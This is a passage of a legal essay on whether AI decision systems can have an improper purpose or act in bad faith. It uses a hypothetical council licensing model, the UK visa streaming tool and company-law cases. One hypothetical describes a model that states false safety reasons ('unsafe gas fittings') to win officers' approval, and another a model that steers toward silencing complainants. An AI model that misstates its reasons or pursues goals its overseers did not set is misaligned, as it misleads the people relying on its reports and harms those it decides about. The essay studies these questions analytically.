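To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the market model scores a refusal at −2 and fewer complaints at +5. It estimates the chance of fewer complaints at 0.8 if it refuses the fruit seller and 0.2 if it approves her. She will lose her income if it refuses, but the model scores that loss at 0.

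| | Score for refusing | Score for approving | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | Refuse |
| Fewer complaints guaranteed | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 | Approve |
| Lost income guaranteed | 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | Refuse |

If complaints were certain to fall anyway, the model would have no reason to accept the drawbacks of refusing her, so it intended to reduce complaints. Her loss of income was a side effect, because the model would refuse her even if she were certain to lose the money anyway.

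The published formula is a little different, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not make the outcome certain. They hold it at whatever the chosen action would have produced and give the alternative the benefit of it. Write EU for expected utility, a for the action chosen, b for the best alternative and O for a set of outcomes. The agent intends to affect everything in O by doing a if

EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with O as it would have been under a)

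and no smaller set within O would make this true. In the market example, approval now gets the 0.8 chance of fewer complaints that refusal would have brought. It scores 0.8 × 5 = 4, which beats refusal's 2, so the answer is the same.

The formula refers to sets because an agent can have two reasons that would each be enough. Suppose that refusing the fruit seller would also clear a fire lane, which the model values at 3. Refusing now scores 5 and approving still scores 1. If either the fall in complaints or the clear fire lane is held fixed alone, approving scores 4, and the model still refuses. Under a test that held only one outcome fixed at a time, neither would count as intended. With both held fixed, approving scores 7 and the model would approve, so both count as intended under the definition.

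If the model had placed no value on fewer complaints, it would still have refused her because of the fire lane, by 1 to 0. Under the Australian but-for test for mixed purposes, the improper purpose would therefore not invalidate the refusal. The formal definition still counts fewer complaints as part of what the model intended, which makes it closer to the English test of whether an improper purpose materially influenced the decision.

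Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then add a step to identify which result the agent was hoping for. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. They therefore say that the agent intends the best result it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues found a flaw in this definition. Suppose a video app gains whenever people keep watching, and its best possible result is for a user to fall asleep with it running. The app cannot make anyone fall asleep, but under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it intends that result.

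Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by looking at each situation separately. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, complaints would fall in 20 whatever the model did, in 60 only if it refused, and in 20 not at all. These figures produce the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. Under the revised definition, the model intentionally reduces complaints only in the 60 cases where the reduction depends on its refusal.

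### Who draws the diagram?

To apply either definition, someone has to decide which events to include and which ones cause others. The fruit seller's lost income was a side effect because the example assumed that it did not help reduce complaints. Suppose instead that she stops complaining because she has run out of money and left town. If she were certain to lose the income even when approved, approving her would bring the same 0.8 chance of fewer complaints and would score 4. The model would then approve her, so it intended her to lose the money as a means of stopping her complaints, even though it valued the loss itself at 0.

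Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show the same thing with a runaway trolley that will stop only if it hits a man on a side track. If the diagram treats the collision and his death as separate events, whoever diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death. If it treats them as one event, that person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent" and that people may disagree about the right model.

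The purpose we attribute to the system also depends on which alternative we compare its decision with. Suppose the council must remove one stall to clear the fire lane, and the system removes a fruit seller's stall instead of a baker's. It acted both to clear the lane and to reduce complaints if the alternative was removing no stall. But if the alternative was removing the baker's, it acted only to reduce complaints, because either removal would have cleared the lane. The fruit seller's lawyer would want the comparison with the baker, and the council's lawyer would want the comparison with removing no stall. A judge would probably find the comparison with the baker more useful, since it isolates the reason for choosing the fruit seller.

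The example also assumes that someone knows the model's probabilities and utilities, which nobody can observe directly in practice. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of their definition, based on whether the system changes what it does when someone fixes the outcome in advance. They prove that this version gives the same answer as the one based on beliefs and utilities, provided that the system always makes the best choice for its goals however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet those conditions.

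### Intention as criminal lawyers define it

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law and does not use the "guaranteed anyway" test. Under its definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and aimed at the result. The aim can be explicit or implicit. An implicit aim requires only that the agent had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. An agent also directly intends the steps it needs to take to achieve its aim. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

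Ashton separately defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not need the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will if the bomb goes off. English law can treat him as intending their deaths. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he does not intend them, because he would plant the bomb even if the deaths were going to happen anyway.

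There is also ulterior intent, an intention to do something later if certain circumstances arise. A model whose weights no longer change may already be committed to how it will treat every case. If it will refuse anyone who complains, it has that intention before the fruit seller writes anything, much as the programmer in the Singapore cryptocurrency case set his prices months before the trades.

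Ashton's definitions lead to a different answer about the fruit seller's income. The loss is an almost certain result of refusing her, so the model obliquely intends it. The model may even directly intend the loss, because approving her was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the implicit-aim clause as a description of what courts already do, since someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny meaning to harm them. But the clause is far too broad for licensing, because every refusal costs a trader money and approval is always an option.

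The "guaranteed anyway" test seems to fit improper purpose better. It is close to the distinction between "because of" and "in spite of" in the American veterans case. A council that closes a dangerous stall knows that the trader will lose income, but that is not its purpose in closing the stall. Oblique intent makes more sense in a murder trial, where the aim is to hold people responsible for deaths they knowingly cause.

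### Dennett's intentional stance

All these definitions assume an agent with aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a simple test for whether a system is one. He thought that if we can reliably predict what a system does by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires, then it has them, and there is no deeper fact about whether they are real. He called this taking the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer, for example, does well to assume that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board.

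*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a more cautious version of this view, on which the fact that it is useful to describe AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. It also considers the objection that language models give inconsistent answers to different users and differently worded prompts, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs or desires. Such inconsistency would be a serious problem for the fruit seller's case. If the system refuses complainants when the council sends their details in a spreadsheet but approves them when the same details arrive in a letter, it is hard to say that the system steers towards anything.

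Even consistent behaviour can have more than one explanation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can work out from its behaviour where it believes the food is. We are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. Suppose the market model refuses everyone who complains. It may be steering towards fewer complaints, or towards a safe market while wrongly treating complainants as dangerous. The first explanation corresponds to the vindictive officer and the second to the mistaken one, and only the vindictive officer has an improper purpose.

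Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it pursues that goal. The usual illustration is a mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze. Rajcic and Søgaard object that if the maze has no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse wandering at random looks just like one pursuing cheese as well as it can. They also ask how finely to describe the goal, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger.

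How finely a goal is described would matter in court. The council might say that its system aims at "an orderly market", while the fruit seller says that it aims at "fewer letters to the council". Both descriptions may predict most of the system's refusals, but only the first is a lawful purpose. Judges face the same difficulty with people. Westminster's councillors could accurately be described as selling homes or as selling homes to win votes. A judge can choose between the parties' descriptions without an objective measure of every possible goal, by looking for cases where the two would lead to different decisions.

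The philosopher David Chalmers uses Dennett's idea without accepting all of it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls language models "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the desire. This leaves open whether the desire is real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this definition is too broad. It would mean that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks into questions, had a quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model's beliefs are real.

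### What has to be inside

Other views require the right kind of internal states as well as the right behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that purely behavioural approaches such as Dennett's have gradually fallen out of favour. With an AI system, researchers can also look at the computations. Chalmers wants them to find out which concepts are active in a model and what attitude the model has to them. For example, the same concepts would be active in a model that represents the fact that banks often refuse loans to a certain group and in a model that has the goal of refusing that group loans.

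Lawyers distinguish irrelevant considerations from improper purposes in almost the same way. If the market model represents that the fruit seller has complained, and this lowers her score, it has taken an irrelevant consideration into account. If it represents fewer complaints as a goal, it has something much more like an improper purpose. A researcher who found only a "complaint" concept inside the model would not know which of the two it had.

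Chalmers groups the main philosophical principles about what an internal state represents into two kinds, information and use. On the information principle, a state represents complaints if it reliably occurs when there are complaints. On the use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects, such as whether changing it makes the model act differently towards complainants. Use matters more for goals, because on the usual account a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would achieve that outcome if its beliefs were true. Chalmers accepts that the methods available in early 2025 were better at finding something like beliefs than at finding goals.

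None of this requires a mind. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal in a broad sense, since it aims at a set temperature. He also suggests that researchers can study such "generalized" attitudes without settling whether machines think. Goldstein and Levinstein go further, arguing that language models satisfy the main philosophical theories of mental representation. But they find the evidence less decisive on whether models have dispositions to act, which purposes seem to require.

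### The sceptics

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions needed to mean anything by what they write. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", only the speaker's intention settles whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They think the meaning of words in general depends on intentions in this way, and that a language model cannot plausibly have these intentions, given how it is trained and processes information. On their view, the model's text strictly speaking has no meaning, though it may look meaningful and be very useful.

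One reply is that a model's words could get their meaning from the people who wrote its training data, much as the words in a library book get theirs from its author. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a version of this view, on which models pass on meaning without needing intentions of their own. But they find it hard to explain how a model can use a new name to refer to something that nobody has named before, which is easier to understand if the model has something like beliefs and intentions.

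*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is also sceptical. Even if a model's internal states are reliably connected to the world, and that connection gives its words meaning, it does not follow that the model uses the connection intentionally. The paper concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems really have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them.

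This is a reasonable warning against inferring a mind from fluent text. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is about what words mean, and a system can steer towards an outcome without using words, as the CoinRun model did. If they are right, the market model's recommendation did not mean anything, but the model could still have had a learned goal. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. A judge will probably have to decide a licensing case before those disagreements are settled.

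### What would a court need?

A judge may not need to decide whether an AI model has a mind to apply the rule against improper purposes. An outcome is the model's "functional purpose" if the model steers towards it and would choose differently if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. A model could have a functional purpose with or without a mind. The question is whether a functional purpose is enough like a purpose for the legal rule to apply to it.

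There is a good argument that a system that uses a safety power to silence critics exceeds the limits the legislature set on that power, whether or not the system has experiences. Courts already find purposes in road schemes and statutes without identifying anyone's thoughts. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) makes a related point about competition law, which often prohibits conduct only if its aim is to drive rivals out of business. Courts cannot enforce such rules against an algorithm if they refuse to find intent in it. The same problem arises with improper purpose, since the lawfulness of refusing a market licence can depend on the purpose of the refusal.

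The orthodox legal view points against an AI system having a purpose of its own. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the law almost universally treats an AI system as a mere instrument, and a system with no mind cannot have the guilty mind that most crimes require. But a judge can set aside a refusal without convicting the software of a crime. The principle is a reason to look for a person or body to hold responsible, and it leaves open whether the system was pursuing a goal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that Ayres and Balkin would have the law ascribe intentions to programs, including the intention to cause outcomes that were merely foreseeable.

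A more serious worry is that functional purposes are too easy to find. If a thermostat has one, a judge could call any pattern in a system's decisions a purpose. The "guaranteed anyway" test partly guards against this by excluding side effects and scoring formulas that do not respond to outcomes. A judge could also require that the model steers towards the same outcome across many different cases, and that the improper goal explains its decisions better than the lawful one does. With those limits, a functional purpose is probably enough to count as a purpose. It would still be the model's purpose, and the fruit seller would need a further argument to attribute it to the council.

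Bad faith is different because it normally means dishonesty. Ashton sets out the English test for deceit, a civil wrong. The defendant must state something as fact, know that it is false and intend the other person to act on it, and that person must then act on it and suffer a loss as a result. A model that steers towards fewer complaints might meet none of these conditions. It might openly recommend refusal and give her complaints as the reason.

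Suppose instead that the model's internal states accurately represent her stall as safe, but it writes "unsafe gas fittings" because officers approve refusals that mention gas. This has the structure of a lie, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains why it may not be one. Deception requires an intention to deceive, and lying also requires beliefs and the ability to make assertions. Whether even the most advanced models have any of these is highly controversial. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model has not asserted anything about gas fittings and so cannot have lied about them, although the officer who reads the words will still be misled.

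Bad faith implies personal fault, so even a model with beliefs and goals might not be capable of it. An officer who lies is at fault partly because he could have understood that he owed the fruit seller honesty and chose to cheat her anyway. A functional purpose shows what a system steers towards, but not that the system understood any such duty. The same problem arises when bad faith means not genuinely attempting the task. A model that never uses the inspection records has, in one sense, not tried to judge safety, but it has not shirked the work as a lazy officer would.

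## What happens when no human had an improper purpose?

Suppose the developer trains its model on ten years of the council's licensing decisions to predict which renewals officers refused. Traders who had complained about the council were refused more often than their inspection records would explain. The files do not show why. An officer who has since retired may have disliked them, or most of them may have traded in a part of the market that the council was clearing. The model learns to associate complaints with refusal, and the fruit seller scores 58. Nobody at the developer or the council wanted this or has noticed it.

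Relying on the retired officer's motives does not help her much. Even if he acted from spite, he never handled this application, and he could not have known that a computer would copy his decisions. The supervisors in the American hospital case, by contrast, meant to get that particular technician dismissed. A judge could therefore say that there was no improper purpose, or look for one in what the refusal achieves, in the model, or in what the council does once it finds out.

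### If there was no purpose at all

The simplest answer is that the fruit seller loses on this ground. A purpose is a reason somebody had for using a power, and nobody had this one. Calling the purpose improper would mean accusing the council of punishing its critics, when it only bought a flawed product. She can still argue that the refusal was unlawful on another ground.

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that if a legal rule depends on intent, it "functionally immunizes" anyone who lets a model that nobody can interpret make the decision. Lawyers prove intent from emails and memos, and by cross-examining people. Such a model provides no evidence of this kind, and its users may honestly have no idea what it will do.

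One of Bathaee's examples is a judge who uses an AI system to help sentence offenders. The system has learned from years of past sentences, some of them racially biased, and it gives great weight to postcodes, which correlate with race. The US Supreme Court held in Washington v. Davis (1976) that a neutral law with unequal effects on different races is constitutional unless somebody intended to discriminate. A defendant could show the unequal effects but not the intent, because the judge has none if he mostly follows the system, and in Bathaee's view the system has none either. The old bias continues to affect sentences, and it may get worse if the new sentences become training data.

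The fruit seller is in much the same position. A council whose staff refused complainants would risk losing in court. It is strange that the council could reduce that risk by training a model on those refusals and letting the model continue them.

Bathaee's warning applies most directly to American constitutional law, where a claimant who cannot show intent may never get to examine the system. English and Australian claimants can usually plead another ground. Bathaee also expected models to become harder to interpret as they grew, and did not foresee how much effort researchers would put into examining them.

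He favoured relaxing the requirement to prove intent when an AI system is opaque or poorly supervised. Where a rule concerns somebody's reasons, using an opaque system would itself be initial evidence that the user had no sufficient justification, and the user would have to prove otherwise. He rejected making users liable for all harm because this would not encourage precautions against effects they cannot predict. He also rejected fixed standards of transparency because they might ban whole classes of AI.

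English judges already do something similar when a minister gives no reasons. Under *Padfield*, they can infer that there was no good reason. On this approach, the council would have to justify the refusal using the fruit seller's inspection record. If it could not, she would win, but only because the refusal lacked a good reason, as with malice in law.

### Judging the council by an objective standard

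Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do, and suggest two alternatives to searching for them. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, where a rule requires a person to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. In both cases people and companies would be responsible, not the program.

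Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect freedom. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online understood that his words might frighten people. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging what they could say. A program has no freedom to protect and cannot be scared into silence. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes that someone never committed, there is little point in asking whether it knew the list was false. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such answers.

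Their examples come from defamation and copyright, not from challenges to government decisions. The argument about freedom applies well here, because a council exercising a licensing power has no personal liberty at stake either. But a standard of reasonable care could leave the fruit seller worse off than she is now. If the council tested the model properly and even an expert would have missed the pattern, the council was not careless and she would lose. In ordinary judicial review, a body that counts an irrelevant factor cannot defend its decision by showing that it was careful.

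The presumption about consequences, by contrast, is too broad. Like Ashton's implicit aim, it would cover every refusal, because a trader's loss of income is always foreseeable. A court would have to limit the presumption to consequences that the statute does not allow the council to seek, such as driving out its critics.

It would also have to decide what was foreseeable. Hardly anyone could have predicted the fruit seller's 58, but many people could have foreseen that a model trained on old refusals would repeat whatever was wrong with them. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not escape responsibility because the exact route to a harm was new or obscure. For systems that act without supervision, Bathaee would similarly ask whether the harm was a conceivable result of using an opaque system in that way.

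A judge could also look at what purpose the refusal serves without relying on a presumption, much as the Indian Supreme Court did when it found malice in law. But a formula that copies old refusals has no aim. The judge would have to say that the refusal serves to silence complaints because it is likely to silence them, which would make purpose mean the same thing as effect.

### Treating the model like an employee

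If a licensing officer had refused the fruit seller out of spite, the refusal would be invalid even if every councillor disapproved of it. The officer exercises the council's power, so his purpose counts as the council's. Arguably, the same should apply to a model that does the officer's job and has come to steer towards fewer complaints. Otherwise the council could avoid the rule by replacing the officer with a model. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one, although they think a program has no intentions to attribute to anybody.

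Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to attribute intent to an AI system. They separate whether the system should have legal status from who answers for its conduct. In their view, a court could weigh a set of factors and treat that conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule, without making the system a legal person.

This idea has some history in the law on employers, which Bathaee traces back to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. If a tavern servant sold a customer bad wine that made him ill, the customer could sue the landlord. The landlord had not ordered that particular sale, but he had given an implied general command to sell wine. Judges found deliberate wrongs harder, because they saw no obvious reason to impute a servant's intention to a master who had not agreed to it. Modern law makes employers liable even for deliberate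 wrongs if the employee was acting within the scope of the job.

Bathaee would extend this liability to AI only when a system acts by itself in a critical setting, such as a medical procedure, or when the losses from its failures could easily fall on other people. In other cases, he would make users liable only for carelessness. An employer who is liable for an employee's wrong does not necessarily share the employee's purpose.

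The comparison with the licensing officer is better, but it depends on the officer's authority to use the council's power. If nobody has validly given the model that authority, the refusal is unlawful for the simpler reason that the wrong decision-maker made it. Attribution seems most natural when a statute treats the program's acts as the chief executive's "for all purposes", as Australia's new disability legislation does.

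A more basic difficulty is that the system may have no goal to attribute. The employee argument might work against a system that pursues an outcome over many steps, but not against an ordinary scoring formula, which a market council is more likely to use. The fruit seller's case would then depend on a technical detail that she had no way to discover.

### Once the council knows

If somebody shows the council the pattern and the council keeps using the model, the people responsible for each later refusal know that complaints count against traders. A court could then find that they have adopted the improper purpose. Bathaee thinks that continuing to rely on a system that may be making flawed decisions can be evidence of recklessness or wilful blindness. American courts generally find wilful blindness when someone believed that a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming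 it.

But the council may know about the effect without wanting it, like the manager who regretted the pattern and bought the cheaper product anyway. It might keep the model because the contract has two years to run and a replacement would be expensive. That excuse becomes less convincing with time. If three people have pointed out the problem and the developer could fix it in an afternoon, a judge may reasonably suspect that the council wants the effect.

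This answer also gives the council a reason not to check the system for bias, and it comes too late to help the first traders who lose their licences. Sales pointed out that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to appear. Later claimants would therefore need the early refusals as evidence.

### The visa-streaming tool

The British government has faced a legal challenge over a system with this kind of pattern, a "streaming tool" that the Home Office used to sort UK visa applications. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) describes how the tool rated each application red, amber or green. Caseworkers had to examine red applications more closely and justify approving one to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59%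 of red ones.

Some nationalities were on a "suspect" list, and applications from people of those nationalities were automatically rated red. A nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying and unauthorised work but also visa refusals. Officials refused red applications more often, and those refusals helped to keep the nationality on the list.

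Two hypothetical countries, each with 1,000 equally honest applicants, show how strong the loop could be. The tool rates one country green and the other red. If the colour alone explained the gap in success rates, the green country would have about 5 refusals and the red country about 514. Anyone seeing those figures would think the tool had been right. In reality, weaker applications presumably explained some of the gap.

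The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaigning charity, sought judicial review with help from Foxglove, a non-profit that brings cases about technology. JCWI argued that the tool was irrational and discriminated directly on grounds of race, according to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), written by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of two of JCWI's barristers. The irrationality argument was mainly about the loop, since the tool treated some applications as risky merely because it had done so before.

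The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before a court could hear the case, and denied that it was discriminatory. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, although no judge ruled on either argument.

The Home Office had chosen nationality as a factor and defended its use, so this was not purely a case of a pattern that no human wanted, but there is no sign that anyone wanted the loop itself. The department never revealed how the tool weighted its factors, and it is unclear whether the tool learned anything as an AI model does. A clerk could have produced the same loop by hand. Foxglove's director, Martha Dark, told Computer Weekly that the tool did not suddenly create bias in the Home Office but did "accelerate and reinforce" it. The market council would have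 the same problem if the developer retrained its model every year on the latest refusals, because each complainant who lost a licence would become new evidence against complainants.

The campaigners also came close to arguing improper purpose without using the term. A ministerial authorisation allowed the Home Office to distinguish between nationalities, but only to decide which applications needed a "more rigorous examination". Foxglove argued that the ratings were helping to decide who got a visa, and cited a 2017 inspection report that called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool". Foxglove was in effect accusing the department of using the authorisation for something other than its purpose, and it did not need to show that any official had planned this.

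Framing the argument as discrimination was probably sensible, because direct discrimination does not require hostility. EIN, an immigration law news service, reported that JCWI compared the tool with a 2004 case in which the House of Lords held that British immigration officers at Prague Airport had discriminated against Roma travellers. The officers had questioned Roma more closely because Roma were more likely to claim asylum, and the judges rejected that defence.

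### Other grounds for the fruit seller

The fruit seller could use at least five other grounds, none of which requires her to show that anybody was out to get her.

| Ground | What she must prove | What stays undecided if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant considerations | Her complaint, or something standing in for it, counted against her | Whether the refusal was aimed at complainants |
| Irrationality | No reasonable council could have refused her, or its reasoning made no sense | Why the council or the model went wrong |
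| Fettered discretion | The council treated the score as final | Whether the score was fair |
| Failure to inquire | No reasonable council would have been satisfied with what it had found out | Whether the model was in fact flawed |
| Discrimination by effect | The scoring disadvantages a legally protected group without justification | Whether the council may penalise complaints as such |

The rule against irrelevant considerations fits her case best. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) notes that the rule can apply to the training of a model as well as to its use. A factor that should not have been in the old files can therefore make a new decision unlawful. Deleting the column that records complaints might not fix the problem, because the model could give her nearly the same score based on the number of emails in her file. An article in *Local Government Lawyer* warns that such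 proxies may themselves be unlawful.

Arvind Salem's June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review extends the argument about training data. American judges call a factor "improper" if Congress did not intend the agency to consider it, which is closer to an irrelevant consideration than to an improper purpose. Salem points out that vendors train language models on vast amounts of text from social media and online forums, much of which no official could lawfully rely on. Racist remarks are common there, and training reinforces what is common, so an agency that uses the model is "in some respect" considering race. A model might also have concrete information about a person from such sources, rather than just guessing from proxies. For example, the market model could have learned from a trader's angry posts about the council.

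As it stands, this argument is too broad. Most officials have read racist remarks too, and no court would set aside all their decisions for that reason. A claimant still has to show that the factor affected the decision she is challenging.

Salem is more persuasive on why judges should not treat a model like an official. Judges cannot directly observe an official's motives either, so they check only that the agency followed a proper procedure. They accept this compromise because governments cannot avoid using imperfect people, and because oaths, whistleblower protection and freedom of information laws encourage officials to be honest. An agency can avoid using AI, and those safeguards have no effect on a model.

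An irrationality challenge is strongest when the mistake is obvious. Salem describes an algorithm in Arkansas that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A score of 58 is not so plainly absurd, especially if the fruit seller's stall had some minor fault. She might do better by challenging the whole system. Daly suggested in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* (2020) that a system could be unlawful if it created a real risk of more than a minimal number of irrational decisions. But he took that test from a Court of Appeal judgment that the Supreme Court reversed the following year.

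A claimant can argue fettered discretion without any evidence about complaints. Grace (2019), in *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?*, listed it among the arguments that people could use against police algorithms, along with failure to take relevant information into account. The weakness of this ground is that a decision based on a perfectly fair score would be just as unlawful if the officer followed the score blindly. The council could correct the error by having him read the fruit seller's file with an open mind, and he might then refuse her again because the low score still worried him.

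In England, a failure to inquire is called a breach of the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case about schools. Claimants can plead it separately from discrimination, as one did against the Home Secretary in *Donald v SSHD* (2024), which was not about AI. The most useful AI case on a failure to check is *Bridges* (Court of Appeal, 2020), although it rested on a statutory equality duty rather than the *Tameside* duty.

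Williams explains in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that South Wales Police had used facial recognition software to look for people on watchlists. Only 82 of its 290 alerts were correct. The rate was 34% for men and 18% for women. A police officer testified that he had seen no sign of bias, but the force did not know what data the vendor had used to train the software, and the vendor withheld the details for commercial reasons. Without needing to find that the software was biased, the court held that the force had breached its duty because it had not tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable bias.

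A rule like that would help the fruit seller, since nobody at her council checked anything. But the equality duty concerns characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and doesn't cover complaining about rubbish. The *Tameside* duty covers any subject but is less demanding, because courts largely let the public body decide how much to find out.

The same limit affects discrimination by effect, which British law calls indirect discrimination. She would need to show a link between complaints and a protected group. If most of the traders beside the bins belonged to one ethnic minority, that group would complain more and lose more licences. The council would then have to show that its scoring was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which would be difficult if complaints did not predict accidents. Under *Davis*, an American claimant who relied on the Constitution would have to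 prove intent.

For most claimants like the fruit seller, losing improper purpose as a ground would not matter much. If her complaint affected the decision, the refusal is unlawful whatever anyone's purpose was. But suppose a model has learned to favour decisions that lead to fewer complaints, without ever using the complaints themselves. It gives great weight to how crowded a pitch is and how close it is to the bins, because traders on those pitches complain most. Both factors have some bearing on safety, and courts generally let the decision-maker choose how much weight to give a relevant factor. Suppose also that the scores are not absurd, an officer reads every file with an open mind, the council has made reasonable checks, and no protected group is worse off.

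None of the five grounds would help her if no human had an improper purpose. If a council leader had chosen the same weights by hand to get rid of complainants, a court could infer that purpose from the design, as the Australian judges did with the Randwick road scheme, and set the refusals aside. But if only a human can have an improper purpose, the same refusals would be lawful when a model arrived at the weights by itself.

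## Do the same rules bind companies, trustees and insurers?

Company directors can issue shares, trustees can choose who benefits from a trust, and a contract may let one side decide something that affects the other. Like a council's powers, these are held for limited purposes, and judges restrict them in roughly the way they restrict a minister's. The private-law cases are useful because judges in some of them say more explicitly whose state of mind a court has to examine.

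### Directors

The leading case on share issues is *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), an appeal from New South Wales to the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Ampol and an associated company held 55% of the shares in R.W. Miller and wanted to buy the rest. Miller's directors preferred a rival bidder, Howard Smith, whose bid could not succeed while the other two companies held a majority. The directors issued $10 million of new shares to Howard Smith, which reduced the other two to a minority, and said Miller needed the money to finish two tankers.

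The trial judge found it "unreal and unconvincing" that the directors had issued the shares mainly to pay for the tankers. He accepted that they had not been trying to keep their own positions, and Howard Smith argued that this was enough to make the issue valid. Lord Wilberforce disagreed, because self-interest is only the most common improper motive. He said that a court should work out what the power is for and then find the substantial purpose for which the directors used it. The court need not accept the directors' own account of that purpose, because it can look at how badly the company needed the money. These directors had used a power to raise capital in order to decide who controlled the company, which was a matter for the shareholders, so the share issue was invalid.

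In Britain the rule is now in the Companies Act 2006, and the UK Supreme Court applied it in *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (Sumption, 2015). JKX's board feared that two shareholders, who together held about 39% of the shares, were trying to get control of the company cheaply. The board sent them formal questions about who had interests in their shares and thought the answers inadequate. Shortly before the annual meeting, it used a power in the company's constitution to suspend their voting rights.

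The board could use that power only to press shareholders to answer or to penalise them for failing to, according to the summary of the ruling in *Eclairs Group Ltd & Anor v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (Matrix Legal Support Service, 2015). The board had reasonable grounds for its suspicions, but its purpose was to influence the vote at the meeting, so the restrictions were invalid. *UK Supreme Court rules on the duty of directors to exercise powers* (Osborne Clarke, 2015) quotes the judgment's description of the test for directors as "necessarily subjective", meaning that it depends on what the people who acted were actually trying to do.

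Lord Sumption also discussed boards that act for mixed purposes. He favoured the but-for test that Australian courts apply to public bodies, but only Lord Hodge agreed with him on this point. The other three judges left the question open because counsel had not argued it at the hearing. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2015) reports that the court had withdrawn an earlier draft of the judgment for the same reason.

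Suppose a board asks an AI system how to raise money, and the system recommends selling new shares to a friendly fund. The sale would cut a troublesome shareholder's holding from 30% to 20%. If the directors notice this and approve the sale because of it, the case is no different from *Howard Smith*.

The model may have learned from old deals in which companies facing a hostile shareholder sold shares to their allies. If no director notices this, the case is harder, because the directors only want to raise money and a judge applying a subjective test has no improper purpose to find. Lord Wilberforce's way of checking the directors' story also becomes less reliable. If the company already had plenty of cash, a judge would normally suspect that they had some other reason for selling shares, but they may have done so simply because they believed the model's confident recommendation.

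The directors may still have broken their separate duties to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. A careless director may have to compensate the company, but carelessness does not by itself undo the share issue.

### Trustees

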